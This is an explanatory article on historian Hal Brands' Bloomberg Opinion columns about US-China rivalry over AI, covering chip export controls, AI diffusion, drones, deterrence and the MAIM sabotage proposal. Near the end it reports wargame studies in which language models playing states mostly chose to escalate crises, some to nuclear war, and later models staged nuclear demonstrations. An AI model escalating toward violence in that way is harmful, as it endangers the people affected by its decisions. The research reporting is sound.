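# Hal Brands' Bloomberg Opinion column on geopolitics and the US–China AI race

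## Who is Hal Brands, and what view of the world does his column start from?

Hal Brands (born 1983) is an American historian of US foreign policy and a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. He holds the Henry Kissinger professorship in global affairs at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) and is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative research institute in Washington. He studies great-power competition, the long rivalry between the strongest states over security, wealth and the rules other states live by. Since 2025 he has often written about artificial intelligence as part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

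Brands has a doctorate in history from Yale, and several of his books use past rivalries to argue about present policy. The earlier ones include *Latin America's Cold War* (2010) and *What Good Is Grand Strategy?* (2014), a study of American statecraft from Truman to George W. Bush. *The Twilight Struggle* (2022) draws lessons from the Cold War for today's rivalries. In *Danger Zone* (2022), Brands and the political scientist Michael Beckley present China as a peaking power, a state that has risen fast, now faces slower growth and stronger opponents, and may therefore take risks. *The Eurasian Century* followed in 2025. Brands has also edited a book on AI and geopolitics. It opens with the axiom "Technological revolutions make geopolitical revolutions," which Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University quotes in a book note.

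He has also worked in government, as special assistant to the secretary of defense for strategic planning from 2015 to 2016, under President Obama, according to The Wire China's *Hal Brands on Navigating America's Danger Zone with China* (2022). A later profile, The Wire China's *Hal Brands on the Axis of Autocracies* (2025), also lists his membership of the Foreign Affairs Policy Board, a group of outsiders who advise the secretary of state.

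### The column

The columns are short. AEI, which posts many of them on its own site, lists the recent ones as four-minute reads, and *Four Fatal Problems in the New US Approach to China* (Brands, 2026) is under a thousand words. Brands opens it with that week's news, a phone call between Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. He then sets out the administration's China strategy as its own officials defend it, grants that it "has its logic", and raises four objections. Much of the first half rests on what unnamed officials "privately argue", which readers cannot check. That is normal in a newspaper column, but it makes the columns better evidence of how Brands reasons than of what the administration intends.

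Brands published at least fifteen written pieces between 20 August and about 20 November 2026, more than one a week. The count comes from three 2026 AEI articles, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, *Trump's UN Bluster Didn't Impress Xi, Putin or Iran* and *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future*, and the dated list of his latest work beside each. It may have missed some pieces because the lists have a gap from 29 September to 12 October. The lists also don't name publishers, so one or two of the fifteen may have run somewhere other than Bloomberg.

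| Subject, going by the title | Pieces | Titles |
|---|---|---|
| AI and the rivalry with China | 3 | *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*; *AI Is Redrawing the Map of the US-China Rivalry*; *How the US Can Survive the AI Danger Zone* |
| Russia and Ukraine | 2 | *Putin's Shadow War Against Europe Is Getting More Intense*; *Trump Just Can't Figure Out How to Make Peace in Ukraine* |
| Middle East | 1 | *Saudi Arabia Can't Trust the US but Has No Other Options* |
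| Latin America | 1 | *Trump's "Donroe Doctrine" Gets a Reality Check in Brazil* |
| Defence | 2 | *Sea, Space, and Cyberspace Are All Under Siege*; *The Pentagon Needs More Than Killer Drones* |
| Several rivals at once, or American power in general | 6 | *The US Has Entered Its Aging, Endangered Hegemon Era*; *The Whole World Is in Crisis. Get Used to It*; *How to Survive in a World Without Rules*; *Trump's UN Bluster Didn't Impress Xi, Putin or Iran*; *Five Ways Trump Can Still Change the World*; *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future* |

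AI accounts for a fifth of the titles. None of the articles is solely about Iran, though Brands gave an interview about the war there on 19 August. His interest in AI looks fairly new. The Japan Times carried twenty of his commentaries between April 2021 and December 2024, fifteen of them on Russia or its war in Ukraine and none on AI. The newspaper's editors chose which pieces to run, so the sample may understate how much he wrote on other subjects.

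Bloomberg keeps the column behind a paywall, so many readers see it in copies elsewhere, which vary in quality. AEI's reposts keep his original English. A Korean newspaper's English page carries his August 2025 column under the title *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, but someone has apparently translated the text into Korean and back into English. That version conveys his general argument but not in his own words.

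### Technology and the rules

In *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, Brands (2025) started from a general claim about history. He wrote that great-power competitions are fundamentally technological contests, and that the country that sets the pace in an era's main technologies "tends to set that era's rules". Most of his argument about AI and China follows from this claim.

He gave a fuller version in late 2025, when James Pethokoukis interviewed him for AEI's podcast *Political Economy*. He said a country must dominate both the key technologies and the processes that turn them into broad economic gains. Britain did so in the nineteenth century and America in the twentieth, he said, and "somebody" will in the twenty-first. In this view, wide use of an invention leads to higher productivity and better weapons, and the resulting wealth and military power give a country a say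 over how other states trade, sail and settle their borders. He groups AI with quantum technology, synthetic biology and advanced robotics as technologies with that potential, though he noted that in many cases nobody had yet proven their value.

The second condition changes what winning would mean. He thinks there are two races, one to reach the technology first and another over diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy, a government or an army. Winning the first could bring a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from getting there before rivals. People often picture the AI race as having a finish line like this, he said, and the first country to build nuclear weapons did gain a significant military edge. But a country could be ahead in one race and behind in the other. It might, for example, lack the strongest model and still supply much of the world with open-weight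 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

The premise is historically plausible but thinly supported. It rests on two cases, and in both the technological leader also had the strongest navy and the deepest financial markets of its day, so it is hard to say how much of its rule-setting came from technology. The United States was also the world's largest industrial economy well before the First World War, yet Brands dates its role in running the international order to "most of the past 80 years", that is, from 1945, decades later. Technological leadership may well be necessary, then, but a government must also want to set the rules and have allies who will go along with it. Brands would probably not object, since his main complaint about Trump is that Trump does not want that role.

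### Eurasia and the "ordering power"

Pethokoukis asked whether the rivalry with China was another case of a rising power challenging an established one, as Athens challenged Sparta. Brands saw a lot in the comparison but prefers to start from geography. In the modern era, he said, large aggressive states inside Eurasia have repeatedly tried to conquer big parts of it and use them as a base for projecting power around the world. His examples are Napoleon, Germany in both world wars and the Soviet Union. He sees a similar pattern in China today, particularly when it is grouped with Russia, Iran and North Korea, each of which is trying to change the balance of power in its own region.

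The comparison fits the present less closely. China has not overrun most of a continent, as Napoleon and Hitler did, and four governments each trying to change the balance of power in their own region are some way from one power seizing all of them. Brands still fears a similar outcome. If China and its partners came out on top, he expects an economic system that China dominates, less room for democracy and human rights, and more of the land-grabbing he sees in Ukraine and the South China Sea.

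He contrasts this with the United States, which he calls an "ordering power". An ordering power is a superpower that uses some of its strength in ways that benefit other countries, such as keeping sea lanes open, anchoring the world economy and upholding common norms. He describes the result as good for America and for many other countries. He told Pethokoukis that Trump's ideal America is still a superpower but may no longer be an ordering power. At its worst it starts to become predatory, as when Trump talks of taking the Panama Canal, Canada or Greenland, the sort of behaviour Washington condemns in Beijing and Moscow.

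In late 2025 Brands still treated that talk as dangerous rhetoric, because Trump had done little to act on it. By February 2026 he was writing that the threat to take Greenland from Denmark had caused a "pointless, counterproductive rift" in the transatlantic alliance.

He does not expect diplomacy between the two leaders to change the situation fundamentally. In the February column he conceded only that it can get sensitive messages through to an isolated Xi. His November column on the summit in Shenzhen, China, seems to have been harsher. AEI summarises it as a warning against being fooled by a "ridiculous" meeting at a time when proxy wars, in which great powers back opposing sides, have become normal from Ukraine to the Red Sea.

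### Is he a "hawkish realist"?

Brands is a hawk, meaning that he favours firm pressure, including military strength, against rival states. In 2019 he argued against withdrawing all American troops from Afghanistan. In 2021, after the withdrawal, he denied that the war had been a cynical misadventure, and in 2023 he wanted Washington to press its advantages over Iran. But his hawkishness has limits. He also wrote in 2023 that Ukraine's future did not lie in NATO, and in February 2026 he said that America had "overdone the posturing" on Taiwan and human rights while it and its allies underspent on defence. He preferred to speak softly and build a bigger stick for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses.

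"Realist" is the harder half of the label. Realism explains world politics mainly by power and insecurity among states, and much of Brands's reasoning does the same. When American forces seized the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Brands called it a "body blow" to Chinese influence in Latin America and did not discuss in the column whether the seizure was lawful. He also worried that a carrier group sent to threaten Iran had come from the South China Sea. In this view, ships and influence are finite, and their value depends on where they stand relative to the main rival.

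Many realists start from the same point but favour the opposite policy, restraint, which means fewer American military commitments abroad. (*Reciprocal* restraint, in Brands' writing on AI, is a separate idea, in which one side slows down only if the other does too.) These realists argue that if states naturally balance against threats, rich allies will arm themselves once America stops doing it for them, and a crusade for a democratic order only creates more enemies. Brands rejects this argument on two grounds.

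One is practical. China is so large, he told Pethokoukis, that only a coalition can match it in supply chains, industry and arms production. He also reckons that European allies would need ten to fifteen years to build forces that could fight effectively without the United States, even if they raised defence spending to as much as five per cent of GDP tomorrow. A supporter of restraint could reply that Europeans will only start building those forces when they believe the Americans are leaving, and Brands' estimate does not settle that dispute.

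The other ground is not a realist one. A strict realist thinks it makes little difference whether a great power is a democracy, since position and fear drive its conduct either way, but Brands thinks it matters a great deal who writes the rules, because autocracies would write worse ones. He is better described as a defender of American primacy who believes in a liberal order and makes much of the case for it in balance-of-power terms.

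This also explains Brands' mixed view of Trump. He credits Trump with starting the American turn towards competition with China in his first term. In the February column he praised Trump for getting Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to aim higher militarily, and he found the deals on critical minerals promising, if slow. But he disagrees with Trump about what the pressure is for. He told Pethokoukis that Trump was not a China hawk in the AEI sense, because security hawks care about Taiwan, the South China Sea and the military balance, while Trump cares about trade and wants a deal. Brands thinks Trump imposed many of the first-term export controls largely to have something to bargain with. These controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Brands calls it "madness" to sell such chips to China while preparing for a possible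 war with it.

Brands' criticism of Trump's approach to allies is more about method. He said Trump could be roughly realigning the alliances and getting more out of them, or he could be wearing them away. Brands was in South Korea the week after an American immigration raid in Georgia that South Koreans took as a national humiliation, while their government was defending a promise to invest $350 billion in the United States. He found it ironic that Trump's hard bargaining works only as long as the allies believe they can count on American protection.

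### What he does not claim to know

Pethokoukis also asked how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, might shift the balance of power. Brands began by saying that he was "not competent to assess some of the technical claims" about whether AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, is feasible. He also said he was not the person to decide whether the machines will kill everyone in ten years.

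The admission does not weaken his argument much, because he needs only a modest chance that AI will bring economic and military benefits. On that basis, he wants American strategists to think as hard about using AI as a tool of national power as their predecessors did about nuclear weapons. The admission does limit him when he weighs competition against safety. He told Pethokoukis that the more alarming scenarios deserve to be taken seriously but should not paralyse the United States, since others will move ahead even if it does not. The right balance between racing and caution depends on how other states will behave, which is a question for a historian of great-power rivalry, and on how likely the alarming scenarios are, which is partly a technical question.

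## How does he think the United States could lose the AI race?

In his Bloomberg column of 12 August 2025, *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, Brands argues that the United States could keep building the best AI models and still lose, because China may put AI to use faster and because Washington is giving up its means of holding China back. He defines the race as "the competition to reach and exploit breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", which includes using AI as well as developing it.

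### The August 2025 column

Both governments had published AI plans the month before. The Trump administration's plan called for less regulation, more data centres and more American technology abroad, and it included export controls. China's plan came out three days later. Its thirteen points were mostly about diplomacy, because Beijing wanted to lead in writing the norms for how countries develop and use AI. Chinese diplomats have continued this effort, and *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a campaign that reached a United Nations meeting in May 2026.

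Brands accepted that America was ahead. He reported that US officials put the lead at up to two years. He considered OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI world-class, but said DeepSeek and other Chinese firms were catching up quickly. He also thought the contest was about more than speed, and he spent the rest of the column on weaknesses in the American position.

He began with China's skill at applying AI. Chinese manufacturers are adding robots and automating factories on a large scale, and the state uses AI to tighten its control at home. China's authoritarian government can also direct the inventions of private firms more easily than Washington can. China spreads its technology and technical standards to developing countries through the Digital Silk Road, its programme for building digital infrastructure abroad. Its companies do especially well with open-weight models, which suit start-ups.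 Brands concluded that China was putting itself in a position to win users and market share even if its models never led.

In spring 2025 Trump signed agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to build large data centres there and draw both countries into the American AI ecosystem. Brands thought the deals could turn out well, but could also go badly wrong if Chinese companies used the data centres to gain access to advanced chips, or if Iran attacked them with missiles and drones. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises a similar concern, that adversaries may take an interest in such sites as a way to harm a rival.

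Brands was harshest about export controls. In his account, Trump wanted a trade deal with China so much that he put off updating and tightening the chip rules. Trump then pushed the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD into giving the government a share of what they earn from selling advanced chips in China. Export officials are supposed to weigh a company's profit against the risk to national security, but under this arrangement the government profits too, so it has a reason to approve more sales. Brands thought Trump was right about how much the race matters, but wrong to think America could win while giving away some of its best advantages.

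The column is stronger on chips than on AI adoption. Brands presents slow adoption as a serious American weakness but proposes nothing that would get American companies or government agencies to use AI faster.

Later that year, Pethokoukis asked Brands whether Trump understood what it would mean to trade advanced chips for soybean sales. Brands thought Trump did, up to a point. He said Trump wants America to be the AI superpower but is also obsessed with the trade balance, and so overvalues Chinese soybean purchases. Brands was pleased that Trump had backed away from the most far-reaching proposals to loosen the chip rules when he met Xi in South Korea. But he said the controls had been "essentially frozen in place" for most of the presidency, and he thought policy had gone backwards on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

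### Several races at once

For his point about Chinese factories, Brands cited a *Foreign Affairs* article by Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the RAND research institute. They argue more broadly that the United States and China are in at least five AI races. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they write that America has a narrow lead in one of them.

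| Race | The US position, according to Kahl and Mitre | What they want Washington to do |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation, up to AGI | A fragile lead, with the top Chinese models only months behind | Secure computing power, energy and talent for the labs; enforce strict chip controls; protect the labs from spying |
| Military and intelligence use | Slow procurement and no early access to the newest models, while China can quickly turn commercial technology to military use | Develop applications jointly with AI companies |
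| Use across the economy | Strong in software, behind in manufacturing and robotics | Offer tax credits and grants for industrial AI; retrain displaced workers |
| The world's AI infrastructure | Investment flows to rich partners, while China offers poorer countries "good enough" systems | Back digital infrastructure and access to US cloud computing in developing countries |
| The "race to the bottom" on safety | Both countries feel pressure to cut corners | Rehearse for disasters; cooperate with China on a few safety issues |

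Brands' column covers much the same topics as the first four rows, but it doesn't discuss the possibility in the last row, that both countries could lose.

Brands told Pethokoukis only that he didn't know that the United States was doing as well at using AI as at leading-edge innovation. The best 2026 evidence on this is mixed, and much of it is in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan's April testimony to a House committee (Chan, 2026). Chan reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Chinese robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China also added over 540 gigawatts of power capacity that year, which will help it run data centres.

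But downloads are free, and American companies earn far more from their models. Chan noted that many people in the industry think Google's Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving technology, and he credited American start-ups and enterprises with spreading AI across the economy. The United States seems weaker in factories and open-weight models than in AI adoption generally.

China's advantage in open-weight models may not last either. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk, who also writes for AEI, expects the strongest Chinese models to stop being free to download. If he is right, China will lose some of the appeal to foreign developers that worried Brands.

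### How big is the American lead?

By late 2026, most estimates put the US lead over China at well under a year. Chan told Congress in April that the top Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". In November, a group of senators cited estimates of six to nine months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Those figures probably don't show a collapse from the two years in Brands' column, because "up to two years" was the top of a range, and Kahl and Mitre already thought the gap was a matter of months at about the time Brands was writing. A lag in months also depends on which tasks the analyst compares, and it matters more when models are improving quickly. The safer conclusion is that the American lead was smaller in 2025 than some officials believed, and that it has lasted.

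China has stayed close despite having much less computing power. One reason, according to Chan, is that Chinese labs save computing power by designing models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text and by storing the numbers inside a model less precisely. They also use distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs of doing this to its models on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation can explain only part of the progress, because Chinese researchers have also published real innovations. Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad probably helped too.

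Spending also contributes to the gap between Chinese and American models. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese labs would have fewer chips than American ones even if Washington dropped its export controls, so the gap is not a direct measure of the controls' effect.

### The dispute over chips

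Companies need very large numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model, and still more to serve it to millions of users. The case for controls is that if China has fewer chips, it should fall behind in both innovation and diffusion. Brands pointed out that even Chinese companies admit the controls have slowed them down.

Brands also relied on Ben Buchanan, a former White House official, who argued that Trump was giving China access to the chips it needs to improve its cyber warfare and drone attacks. Buchanan was defending a policy he helped shape. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing *WIRED*, lists him among the people behind the Biden administration's October 2022 controls. His argument still supports Brands's case well because it doesn't depend on any forecast about AGI. A government that thinks AGI is decades away may still not want to sell a rival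 the means to build better weapons.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's White House adviser on AI, made the best-known argument for the other side. He said it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. On this view, America wins if most of the world builds on its technology. Nvidia, which has an interest in selling to China, has called the controls "misguided". The advisory firm American Global Strategies thinks they will hurt America more and China less as Chinese substitutes improve. Its paper *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* adds that whichever country ends up with the largest AI ecosystem will need a significant presence in the Chinese market. The firm would keep controls only at narrow chokepoints.

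Brands told Pethokoukis that the argument about keeping China "hooked" on American technology was spurious, and "sort of laughable" after fifteen years of Chinese industrial policy. Chan's history of the industry partly supports him. China founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading the world in all major parts of the industry by 2030. It was clearly going to try to make its own chips whether or not Nvidia could sell there. But Chan also says that American restrictions, first under Trump and then under Biden, greatly accelerated the effort. Brands' reply addresses whether China would try, but not how quickly it would succeed.

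The Chinese dependence on American technology that Sacks wanted to preserve is already weakening quickly. Chinese chips took nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Part of that shift reflects American rules that stopped Nvidia from selling its best products, so it overstates how good the Chinese chips are. The production plans are harder to dismiss. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. Huawei has also made its chips more compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so Chinese developers can switch to them more easily.

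Limits on chip sales give Chinese manufacturers a protected home market, but limits on chipmaking machinery hold them back. They cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so they use older equipment, which wastes more chips and makes each one more expensive. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. A government could therefore accept much of Sacks's argument about chips and still want to keep the machinery out of China.

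Chan thinks chip controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. He would keep them but put more effort into energy, open-weight models and academic research at home. If he is right, the dispute is largely about timing. The case for controls is stronger if the next few years will decide a great deal than if AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Brands wants strong controls but also argues that slow, broad diffusion may decide the contest. He could defend holding both views by pointing to the military danger, or by arguing that China needs chips to run AI widely as well as to train it, but he doesn't explain in the column how he weighs an early advantage against a stronger Chinese chip industry later.

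### What the rules allow in late 2026

American policy has since moved closer to Brands' position on one of his main worries, Chinese access to chips through third countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad when they cannot buy it. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department chose a procedure that let it skip the usual public comment.

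The rule took effect on 19 November. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that could supply substantial computing power to firms headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Without special approval, a data centre may give such firms no more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing capacity. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, while Chan describes American data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The department also extended its licensing requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass chips on.

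The leak it is trying to stop appears to be large. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of its findings. That would be enough to fill at least one of the largest American data centres. If the figure is roughly right, the controls of the past few years were much weaker in practice than on paper, and critics who say they failed to stop China are partly judging a policy that Washington did not fully enforce.

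EconoTimes has also reported that US records show approvals for direct sales of more than 879,000 AI chips to China. The approved chips have not necessarily been delivered, but approving so many is hard to reconcile with a policy of denying China computing power. Trump's statements add to the confusion. On 20 November he said he was keeping data centres out of other countries because China would take them all, which, taken literally, would rule out his Gulf projects. He then said that he had not briefed his own officials. *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (Fedasiuk, 2026), a paper from Brands' own institute, recommends a more consistent policy of exporting American computing power to the world, "just not to China".

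### Is it a race at all?

Some critics dispute that the two countries are racing towards the same goal. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to use AI across industries, above all to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" towards general AI. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Chan likewise told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

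This is good evidence about Chinese policy, but a government may not publish all of its goals. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have also all said they hope to build AGI.

*Transformer* also argues that American companies promote the idea of a race because it helps them win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later decided that it was a sales pitch. Brands similarly accuses some people who want to sell chips to China of arguing from self-interest. These accusations are a reason to check the claims more carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false.

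Brands' emphasis on diffusion answers much of this criticism. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the belief in "a single finish line and a single victor", but Brands doesn't believe in a finish line either. Beijing may care more about factories than AGI, but that doesn't weaken his argument, because he thinks that is how China could win. The writer Sebastian Mallaby expressed a similar view in CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), saying the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

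Brands would find it harder to give up the idea that the race has a single winner, because he believes that the leading technological power tends to set the rules. But much of each country's adoption of AI doesn't hurt the other. A Chinese hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients faster takes nothing from an American one. Brands' argument is most convincing for export markets, technical standards and military advantage, where the two countries compete directly. "Competition" would describe all this better than "race", and he doesn't seem to mind much which word people use. He used both in his interview with Pethokoukis and left the choice open.

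The word does not appear in a later headline, *AI Is Redrawing the Map of the US-China Rivalry*, which AEI lists under 13 October 2026. The title suggests that Brands was by then writing about how AI changes the rivalry as a whole. But editors usually write newspaper headlines, so the change of wording may not be his.

Calling the competition a race can still do harm. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant pointed out that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

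## What does he say about AI in war, deterrence and slowing down?

Brands expects AI to matter in a war over Taiwan. He thinks an American lead in AI makes war between the great powers less likely, and he makes any slowdown in the United States conditional on a matching one in China.

### Drones and battlefield awareness

In the late 2025 interview with Pethokoukis, Brands said AI could give commanders a better picture of the battlefield in a Western Pacific war. He said it could also coordinate many small weapons as a "lethal swarm" in the Taiwan Strait, which a Chinese invasion force would have to cross.

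The first is already happening. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the US military, uses AI to monitor satellites, direct drones and support commanders' decisions, according to Jacquelyn Schneider in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*. Schneider, who runs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, lists AI-operated drone swarms among future uses.

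A swarm also needs a great many drones. Brands thought the United States probably could not build enough for a war tomorrow. He was more hopeful about a war three or four years away, if the Pentagon pushed hard on existing projects and worked with friendly countries. Some of those countries have industries better suited to making the kinds of drones used in recent wars, and he ranked Ukraine high among today's "drone superpowers".

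In October 2026, Brands published *The Pentagon Needs More Than Killer Drones*. Around the same time, others warned that new weapons would not be enough unless the armed forces also changed. In *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war*, Livingstone (2026) reported that the retired general David Petraeus had praised the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command but wanted much faster and deeper reform. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) used autonomous drones as a case study and identified eight bottlenecks in carrying out the Pentagon's AI plans.

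### Two questions about AGI

Pethokoukis asked how much time the Pentagon should spend on AGI. Brands separated two questions. The first is about loss of control, where AI itself comes to threaten humanity. The second is how the United States would use AI as a tool of national power in a conflict, and how China would use it if it reached AGI first. He wanted "a ton of time" spent on the second, which analysts seem to have neglected. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that the effect of AGI on the US–China rivalry had received less rigorous attention than the technology itself.

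He was more doubtful about some of the fears behind the first question. In many doomsday scenarios, AGI leads to disaster through crises, autonomous weapons and runaway escalation. Brands thought much of this thinking rested on "a faulty understanding of how international politics work" and often on a misreading of the Cold War. He called the history "a whole rabbit hole" and did not elaborate.

The Cold War offers Brands some support. Washington and Moscow confronted each other over Berlin and Cuba with enormous arsenals, and each time their leaders found a way out. Schneider makes a related point about the First World War. She holds responsible the people who built the arsenals and believed they could win with them, while some scholars later blamed railways, telegraphs and steam for a war that nobody had wanted. On this view, new weapons do not start wars by themselves. Still, a few crises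 that ended well are a small sample, and luck may have played a part.

Brands' objection also applies to only some of the scenarios, because Cold War history has little bearing on whether developers can keep control of a very capable AI system.

### American advantage as the basis of stability

Brands developed his views on deterrence in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection he edited, published by Johns Hopkins University Press in July 2026. He wrote the introduction and the last of its eighteen chapters, "Seeking Stability in the Age of AGI", where he argues that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage".

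Going by the passages that Alnajar quotes, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Technological revolutions upset the existing order among states, and AI may do so too.
2. The ideas about stability that strategists inherited from the Cold War "conceal strategic traps". Presumably the main one is that peace is safest when each side can destroy the other and neither can win.
3. First movers are "eventually overtaken", so a rival's lead in AI would not last for ever.
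4. Stability should therefore rest on American advantage and not on a balance between the two countries.

The fourth step follows from the other three only if a world led by China and its partners would see more seizures of territory, as Brands told Pethokoukis he believes. If he is right, an American lead deters the states most likely to start a war, while an even balance might tempt them.

Alnajar found a weak point in the third step. Brands uses the decline of first movers to argue that rivals' leads will fade, but he does not apply the same argument to America's lead. He could answer that the United States can stay ahead by making the next breakthrough too, though that would require more than reaching AGI first.

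### Deterrence by sabotage

The warning about Cold War ideas is directly relevant to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they argue that other powers would sabotage a state's AI project rather than let that state gain a monopoly on advanced AI. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly.

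Alnajar's review of Brands' book does not mention MAIM, but Brands' thesis implies an objection to it. The leading country is the obvious target for sabotage, and Brands wants that country to be the United States. If China could lawfully, or at least predictably, wreck the leading American project, the United States would lose the advantage he relies on. MAIM's proponents also want to preserve America's strategic advantage, however, and they would have Washington threaten rivals' projects too. They differ from Brands on whether the United States should accept being vulnerable in return.

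The trigger for an attack is also harder to recognize under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but governments could argue for months over whether a training project had become dangerous enough to attack, and one might act on a bad guess. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who contributed a chapter to Brands' book, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

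But the same fear of attack also counts against Brands' argument. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if superintelligence promised decisive military power, China would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action. It might attack American data centres with limited strikes or cyberattacks, in which case the American lead would itself be a cause of war.

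Much depends on whether nuclear weapons would still deter a country that had AGI. An essay in Lawfare treats this as the most important strategic question, because a state that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate can deter even a much stronger opponent. If China kept that ability, it would have less reason to panic about American AGI, but the United States would also gain less from its lead. If AGI took that ability away, the United States would gain far more from its lead, and China would have far more reason to attack. Brands' thesis works best if the American advantage is large enough to discourage an invasion of Taiwan but too small to threaten China's survival.

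### What wargames suggest about escalation

Schneider's chapter in *Geopolitics of AI* offers some evidence on how people behave under this kind of pressure. She concludes that "fear is far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence".

In one of the wargames she describes in her essay, human players were on the brink of nuclear war with no clear way to calm the crisis or defeat the enemy. She then gave them a new cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command and communications. She warned in the instructions that nobody knew how far its effects would reach or how long they would last, but players tended to disregard that uncertainty. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were more likely to use the weapon and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal. Across the games, players routinely overestimated what cyberattacks could do, which raised the chance of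 a first strike.

The finding about fear supports Brands's argument. If frightened governments seldom strike first, China may be less likely to attack American data centres than AI Frontiers suggests. But the finding about overconfidence is a problem for him, because a government that believes it has a decisive technological lead is the most likely to overrate it. An American advantage would then be stabilising only if American leaders had a realistic idea of what their AI could do. Schneider recommends teaching decision-makers about AI's limits and training users to question its output.

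The game tested a cyber weapon, not AI, and its players did not face the consequences of a real nuclear war. Schneider herself says only that AI may make people overconfident, and that early research supports this.

Researchers have also run war games with AI models as the players. In an earlier study involving Schneider, five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, faced fictional crises resembling the invasion of Ukraine and the threat to Taiwan. According to OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, almost all of them preferred to escalate, in some cases to nuclear war. Those models are long out of date. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. At first the players avoided war, though they did stage nuclear demonstrations. The result surprised League and Dawson,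 who think nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from. So Brands is right that runaway escalation is not inevitable, but the experiments do not justify confidence that it will not happen.

### Can an advantage last?

Mark Leonard disputes the "bedrock" on different grounds in the same book. He expects AI to become a commodity that many suppliers can provide at similar quality, which would erase any first-mover advantage. He thinks the deeper contest is over which idea of the human being gets built into the world's digital systems. Alnajar notes that Brands' introduction mentions Leonard's chapter only as a scenario in which alliances break up and leaves out his argument that AI will become a commodity.

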